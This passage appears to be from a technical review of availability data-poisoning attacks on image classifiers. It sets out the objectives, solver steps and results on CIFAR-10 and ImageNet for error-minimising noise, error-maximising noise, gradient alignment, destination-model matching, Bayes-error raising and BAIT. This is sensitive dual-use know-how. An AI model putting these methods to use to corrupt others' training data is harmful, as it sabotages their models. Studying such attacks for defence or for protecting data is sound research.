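*Error-minimising noise* lowers the loss on the altered training images. If $\delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$ and $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \min_{w} \; \sum_i \ell(w; \, x_i + \delta_i, \, y_i)$$

In the procedure that Hanxun Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021, the attacker and the victim lower the same loss, which is the opposite of a zero-sum game. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The attacker trains a randomly initialised model for a few steps on the altered images, adjusts the changes to lower that model's loss further, and repeats both steps until the loss falls below a threshold. The reasoning was that a model with almost no loss has almost no gradient, so it has nothing left to learn from the images.

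A *vanishing-gradient objective* applies this reasoning more directly by making the training gradients small. TensorClog, a 2019 attack, uses this kind of objective.

*Error-maximising noise* raises the loss instead. The attacker first trains a model on clean data, freezes its weights $w_c$, and solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_i \ell(w_c; \, x_i + \delta_i, \, y_i)$$

Adversarial examples are images altered so that a trained model misclassifies them. Attackers normally use them against a model that is already trained, but Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, put them in the training set with their correct labels. They made each image with 250 small gradient steps, resetting any pixel value that left the permitted range to the nearest limit.

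The class-targeted version of this attack also chooses the wrong answer:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_i \ell(w_c; \, x_i + \delta_i, \, g(y_i))$$

Here $g$ maps each class to a different one. On CIFAR-10, Fowl and colleagues used the class three places later in the list, so the frozen model classified altered cats as frogs and altered frogs as trucks. The altered images kept their original training labels, "cat" and "frog".

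*Gradient alignment* applies gradient matching to the whole training set. If $\mathcal{L}'$ is reverse cross-entropy, which falls as the model moves away from the right answers, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_w \mathcal{L}'(D_{tr}, w_c), \; \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(D_p, w_c)\big)$$

The attacker aligns the two gradients only at the clean model's weights, although the victim starts from random ones.

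### What each objective did to CIFAR-10

In their paper on gradient alignment, Fowl and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images altered by up to 8. Accuracy on clean images was 36.83% with gradient alignment, 84.24% with the vanishing-gradient objective and 90.52% with random noise of the same size, compared with 93.16% after clean training. The two objectives can be compared fairly directly because the researchers reimplemented the vanishing-gradient attack in their own code and tested both attacks on the same victim model.

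These figures depend heavily on the details of training. When the same researchers switched to a public training script, gradient alignment left ResNet-18 with 55.34% accuracy instead of 36.83%. Yu and colleagues used the official code for each attack and found the opposite order, with 48.07% for the vanishing-gradient attack and 56.65% for gradient alignment. TensorClog was designed mainly for victims who keep a known feature extractor frozen, so reimplementing it for another setting may have weakened it.

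Error-minimising and error-maximising noise did much more damage. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, error-minimising noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 19.85%, and error-maximising noise reduced it to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The next table compares the two versions of error-maximising noise, again with ResNet-18 as the victim model.

| Dataset and bound | Clean training | Untargeted | Class-targeted |
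|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 94.56 | 40.14 | 23.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 94.56 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| ImageNet, 4 | 66.56 | 45.07 | 3.57 |
| ImageNet, 8 | 66.56 | 36.63 | 1.45 |

The untargeted attack's one-point lead on CIFAR-10 means little, because its results vary between runs and Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that they reported one of the better ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, class targeting, where the attacker chooses the wrong class to push each image towards, worked far better. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack pushes images towards a small number of classes, so the changes don't help a new model tell the labels apart and it doesn't learn to use them. Class targeting gives each label its own kind of change.

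The same paper also compares loss functions. With the bound and the step method held fixed, maximising cross-entropy reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%, while a margin loss reduced it only to 48.40% and a loss called "feature explosion" to 83.26%. The margin loss is probably weaker because it stops increasing once the frozen model is wrong by a set amount. That is enough to fool a finished model, but a new model may need a stronger signal to learn from. The gap also depends on the victim network. With GoogLeNet, cross-entropy gave 7.03% and the margin loss 19.25%.

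The number of solver steps also mattered. Error-maximising noise made with 50 steps instead of 250 left ResNet-18 at 16.53% accuracy. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that adversarial examples made with only 20 steps had failed as training poison in earlier work.

### Why raising and lowering the loss both work

Error-minimising and error-maximising noise move the training loss in opposite directions, yet models trained on either fail on clean images. This is partly because the error-maximising attacker raises the loss of a frozen model, while the victim trains a new one. The new model fits the altered images easily, so by the end of the victim's training, the loss on those images is low under both attacks. In the experiments by Fowl and colleagues, ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of its error-maximising training images, but only 6.16% of the unaltered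 versions.

Yu and colleagues argue that both objectives succeed by creating shortcuts, which are features that predict the labels in the training data but not in ordinary use. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass behind them and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

Suppose a training set has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and a rule based on the animals' shapes gets 90% of them right. The attacker adds one faint pattern to every cat and another to every dog. A rule based only on the patterns gets all 200 right, so training favours it. Clean test images have neither pattern, so this rule does no better than chance on them and is right about half the time.

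To see whether real attacks produce such patterns, Yu and colleagues gave each change the label of its image and trained a linear classifier on the changes alone. It reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising and class-targeted noise and 91.5% on untargeted error-maximising noise. A linear classifier trained on the clean images reached 49.9%.

That result shows that these attacks produce simple patterns, but not that the patterns cause the damage. Yu and colleagues therefore made patterns without any attack objective. For each class, they picked a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered points around it. They then enlarged each coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, scaled the result down until it was faint, and added it to an image of that class. ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 13.54% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data. Making the patterns took less than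 three seconds, while making error-minimising noise took almost an hour.

Liu and colleagues built a similar pattern with a linear classifier $f$ trained on the clean images. They choose each change $\delta$ to minimise

$$\lambda \, \text{CE}\big(f(\delta), \, y\big) + (1-\lambda) \, \text{KL}\big(f(x - \delta), \, \text{uniform}\big)$$

and give the victim $x - \delta$. The first term is the cross-entropy of the classifier when it predicts the label from the change alone, so minimising it makes the change easy to recognise. The second measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the altered image are from equal, so minimising it hides the real content from a linear model. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the attack took 41 seconds on CIFAR-10 and left ResNet-18 at 12.77%. By comparison, class-targeted noise took 11 hours in their tests.

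They then tested directly whether the victim's model relies on the changes by adding changes from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. The model gave the label that belonged to the change 96.36% of the time. For example, it usually labeled a picture of a cat as "ship" when the added change had been made for a ship.

Processing the training images provides further evidence. When Liu and colleagues converted images with error-minimising noise to greyscale before training, accuracy rose from 24.82% to 89.15%, about the same as for clean greyscale images. The images still contained information about the objects, and the model learned it once the easier pattern was removed. Greyscale conversion barely affected class-targeted noise or the linear-classifier attack, but heavy JPEG compression restored accuracy to between 74.6% and 83.4% for all eight attacks tested, compared with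 83.9% for clean images compressed in the same way.

### Limits of the shortcut explanation

A pattern that a linear classifier can recognise doesn't always lower the victim's accuracy on clean images. When Yu and colleagues left out the square patches and changed each pixel separately, accuracy stayed high, although the patterns were still simple. Their victim randomly crops and flips images during training, which probably scrambles patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. A shortcut has to be easy for the victim's own training procedure to learn, and a linear test on the original changes does not measure this.

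A model can also learn useful features from error-maximising noise. Fowl and colleagues relabelled the altered images with the frozen model's wrong predictions, so that a cat altered towards "frog" was labelled "frog". Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to between 76% and 79%. The noise evidently contains features that help a model recognise frogs in ordinary photographs. With the original labels, the victim's model learns to associate those features with "cat" and then misclassifies clean frogs as cats, which explains how accuracy can fall below chance.

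In a further test, they corrected the labels in this way and removed every original photograph of a cat from the training set. The model still learned to recognise cats in unaltered images, using only images of another class altered towards "cat". Such changes can therefore teach the model useful features of a class, even though they act as shortcuts when the labels are wrong.

One attack, a variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training, fails the test of moving changes between images. The model gave the moved change's label only 17.97% of the time, although its accuracy on clean images was also low, at about 20%. The model must have learned something that depends on the change and its original image together.

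*Linearisation.* Liu and colleagues propose a broader mechanism, in which the altered images make a deep network behave more like a linear one. They measure this indirectly, by testing the network's vulnerability to a one-step attack on its inputs, which works best when the network is close to linear. When they altered half the training images with their method, a one-step attack that changed each pixel by 1 lowered accuracy by 44.4 percentage points, compared with 28.0 points for a network trained on a similar number of clean images. All eight poisoning attacks tested made networks more vulnerable to the one-step attack.

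But the network trained on half-altered data still classified 89.73% of clean images correctly. What the vulnerability test measures can therefore increase greatly without ruining accuracy, so linearisation alone can't explain why accuracy collapses when the attacker alters the whole training set.

*Flat training loss.* Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, measure how flat the training loss is by shifting one layer's weights slightly and recording the largest resulting change in the loss. For most attacks this change is small, which they interpret as a sign that training steps achieve little. The loss could also be flat because the network has already fitted the shortcut patterns and has little loss left to change. Class-targeted noise is among the most damaging attacks but did not flatten the loss, so flatness isn't necessary for the damage.

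Ye and colleagues also found that altered images can remain useful for other tasks. They trained networks on Taskonomy, whose images are labelled for several tasks, including scene classification, depth estimation and segmentation, and found that existing attacks had little negative effect. The shortcut explanation fits this result fairly well, since a pattern that predicts a scene's class doesn't help a network find the boundaries between objects. Ye and colleagues suggest that shortcuts for different tasks also conflict with one another. An attacker who wants to make images useless for training therefore needs to know which tasks the victim will use them for.

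### Clean images restore the real features

All these attacks become much weaker when the victim has some clean images. Lu and colleagues altered different shares of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 on each version. They compared error-minimising noise with the zero-sum version of TGDA, which had failed on MNIST when they added only 3% poison. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Training images altered | Error-minimising noise | Zero-sum TGDA |
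|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 94.95 | 94.95 |
| 20% | 94.38 | 93.22 |
| 40% | 93.10 | 92.80 |
| 60% | 91.90 | 91.85 |
| 80% | 86.85 | 85.77 |
| 100% | 19.93 | 16.65 |

One attack lowers the training loss and the other raises it, yet the two columns are almost the same. Both attacks lose nearly all their effect when a fifth of the images stay clean. TGDA's small advantage is hard to interpret because Lu and colleagues did not explicitly limit how much the attack could change each image.

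Even the drop to about 86% happens mostly because the victim has fewer useful images. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on only a clean fifth of CIFAR-10, and it reached 86.5%. Adding the other four fifths gave 86.8% when those images carried error-minimising noise and 88.2% when they carried error-maximising noise. The model learned little from the altered images, but they did not stop it from learning from the clean ones.

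The example with cats and dogs shows why. Suppose 40 of the 200 training images have no pattern. The rule based on patterns gets the other 160 right and guesses on these 40, so it gets about 180 right in total. A model that uses the pattern where there is one and the animal's shape elsewhere gets $160 + 36 = 196$ right. Training now rewards the model for also learning shapes, which it can use on clean test images. How well it learns them depends on the number of clean training images.

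Liu and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument. Let $\alpha$ be the altered share of the data, and let $L_c$ and $L_u$ be the average losses on clean and altered images. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one training step changes the clean loss by approximately

$$-\eta \, \nabla L_c \cdot \big[\alpha \nabla L_u + (1-\alpha) \nabla L_c\big]$$

They assume, with some experimental support, that the two gradients are at right angles. Their product is then zero, which leaves

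$$-\eta \, (1-\alpha) \, \lVert \nabla L_c \rVert^2$$

The clean loss still falls at every step. If 80% of the images are altered, it falls at a fifth of the usual speed for a given gradient, but the altered images never raise it. At $\alpha = 1$, when every image is altered, the expression is zero and the model stops improving on clean images.

This argument can't cover every attack, because a change that raised the clean loss would break its assumption. It also describes how quickly the model fits the clean training images, not how well it does on new ones. Performance on new images depends more on the number of clean training images than on the speed of training. In one experiment, adding 45,000 altered images to the clean ones improved accuracy by less than adding 5,000 clean images did.

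The effect of poisoning depends on which images stay clean as well as how many. When Yu and colleagues added error-minimising noise to every image of one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6%. Overall accuracy was therefore about 85.4% with only a tenth of the training set altered. Altering 20% of the images at random left overall accuracy at 94.1%, because every class still had plenty of clean examples.

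An attacker who only adds images leaves the clean training set in place, so error-minimising noise should do almost nothing. Lu and colleagues confirmed this by adding altered images equal to 3% of the clean data. Error-minimising noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.19 percentage points, while TGDA with its clean-data objective lowered it by 5.54. TGDA could also make larger changes to each image, so the objective may not account for the entire gap.

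The ranking of the attacks therefore depends on the setting. Error-minimising noise came within about three points of zero-sum TGDA when both altered the whole training set, but the clean-data version of TGDA did 29 times as much damage as error-minimising noise when both added 3% poisoned data. An experiment on fully altered data can't show which objective is best for an attacker who controls only part of the training set.

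### Attempts to make partial alteration work

*Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) suggests that the usual two-level objective creates a conflict when some images stay clean. The victim minimises the loss on those images while the attacker tries to maximise the loss on similar ones. TGDA's results show that an attacker can make progress despite this conflict, at least when changes to each image are not tightly limited.

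They avoid the conflict by aiming at bad weights, as in the attacks with target parameters. The attacker trains a "destination" model on correctly labelled extra images together with the images to be altered, whose labels the attacker replaces with random wrong ones. A second model trains on the same extra images and the altered images with their correct labels. After each training step, the attacker adjusts the changes to reduce

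$$\frac{\lVert \theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1} - \theta^{\text{des}}_{t} \rVert^2}$$

where $\theta^{\text{des}}$ are the weights of the destination model and $\theta$ those of the second model. The denominator is the size of the destination model's latest step, which keeps the objective from fading as training slows down. The attacker doesn't need the victim's clean images and can use others from the same source.

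The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different perturbation bounds and altered shares. Clean training gave 94.2%.

| Bound | 20% altered | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

At the usual bound of 8, the attack achieved very little. At 25, about a tenth of the brightness range, it left the model far below the 86% or so that other researchers obtained from a clean fifth of the data alone. The altered images must therefore have done real harm, instead of merely failing to help. Yu and Sakuma also gave the earlier attacks a bound of 25, and the order changed with the altered share:

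| Attack | Accuracy, 80% altered | Accuracy, 100% altered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error-minimising noise | 90.9 | 19.2 |
| Class-targeted noise | 87.2 | 8.2 |
| Patterns without an attack objective | 88.1 | 19.1 |
| Matching a destination model | 60.2 | 19.4 |

Matching a destination model was the least damaging of these four attacks when the attacker altered every image, but by far the most damaging when a fifth of the images stayed clean. A victim who collects data from several sources can detect this attack by training a separate model on each source, because a model trained only on the altered source does badly. In Yu and Sakuma's tests, this check identified the altered source every time.

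*Raising the Bayes error.* Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, use an objective that doesn't refer to a particular model's loss. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of data:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\, 1 - \max_c \, p(c \mid x) \,\big]$$

If 70% of images that look a certain way are cats and 30% are dogs, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the labels of nearby images, measuring distance by the features a neural network computes. They then adjust the images to raise the estimated error of the best answer. This tends to move examples of different classes closer together.

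With a bound of 8, the attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 28.12% when it altered all of CIFAR-10. Error-minimising noise usually does more damage than this. When the attack altered half the images, accuracy was 69.68%. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%, and training on all the images with error-minimising noise on the other half instead gave 92.51%.

The method's proof guarantees that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error won't fall, but not that accuracy on clean images will drop. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, so the best possible classifier for the altered images would still be right about 75% of the time. The model trained on those images was right on only 28.12% of clean ones. Most of the damage must come from something else, such as differences between the altered and clean images.

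The result for half-altered data is also surprising given Yu and Sakuma's experiments, in which a bound of 8 was too small even with 80% of the images altered. The two attacks have different objectives, so the results don't contradict each other. But a 21-point drop relative to training on the clean half alone is a large exception to the usual pattern and needs to be replicated independently.

### Victims who start from a pretrained model

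A victim may also train all the weights of a pretrained network, not just the last layer, so the network already has real features before it sees any of the attacker's images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with every training image altered by at most 8. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82% accuracy under error-minimising noise, compared with 84.10% on clean data. Across six earlier attacks, its accuracy ranged from 23.17% to 82.72%.

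To check that the pretrained features were responsible, they replaced the network's pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time. Accuracy under attack fell steadily as they replaced more layers. Pretraining thus has a similar effect to keeping some clean images, because the model can already recognise the objects and relies less on the pattern.

Error-minimising noise is poorly suited to this victim. The object and the pattern both point to the correct label, so a model that already recognises the object can reach a low training loss without using the pattern. Li and colleagues designed an objective in which the two disagree. Let $\delta^j$ be the change for class $j$, and let $x^i$ be an image from a different class $i$. The attacker solves

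$$\min_{\delta} \; \ell(w; \, x^i + \delta^j, \, y^j) \quad \text{where } w \text{ comes from training on } (x^i + \delta^i, \, y^i)$$

averaged over images and classes. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which each image has its own class's change and its correct label. The outer objective adds the change for "ship" to a picture of a cat and rewards the attacker if the model answers "ship". The change therefore has to be strong enough to override the object. The attacker looks a few training steps ahead when adjusting it, and moves from wrong classes that the model easily confuses with the right one to classes that it considers least likely.

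This attack, called BAIT, reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40% on CIFAR-10 and 20.77% on CIFAR-100. The model's CIFAR-100 accuracy was 55.73% with clean data and 55.53% with error-minimising noise. BAIT also uses a neural network to generate the changes and a pretrained model to craft them, so these results don't isolate the effect of the new objective.

How well an attack works can also depend on the pretrained network. Of the six earlier attacks, the one that most damaged ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy to 23.17% but left a pretrained ResNet-50 at 71.42%. Error-minimising noise did more damage to ResNet-50, reducing its accuracy to 57.54%, while BAIT reduced it to 14.82%.
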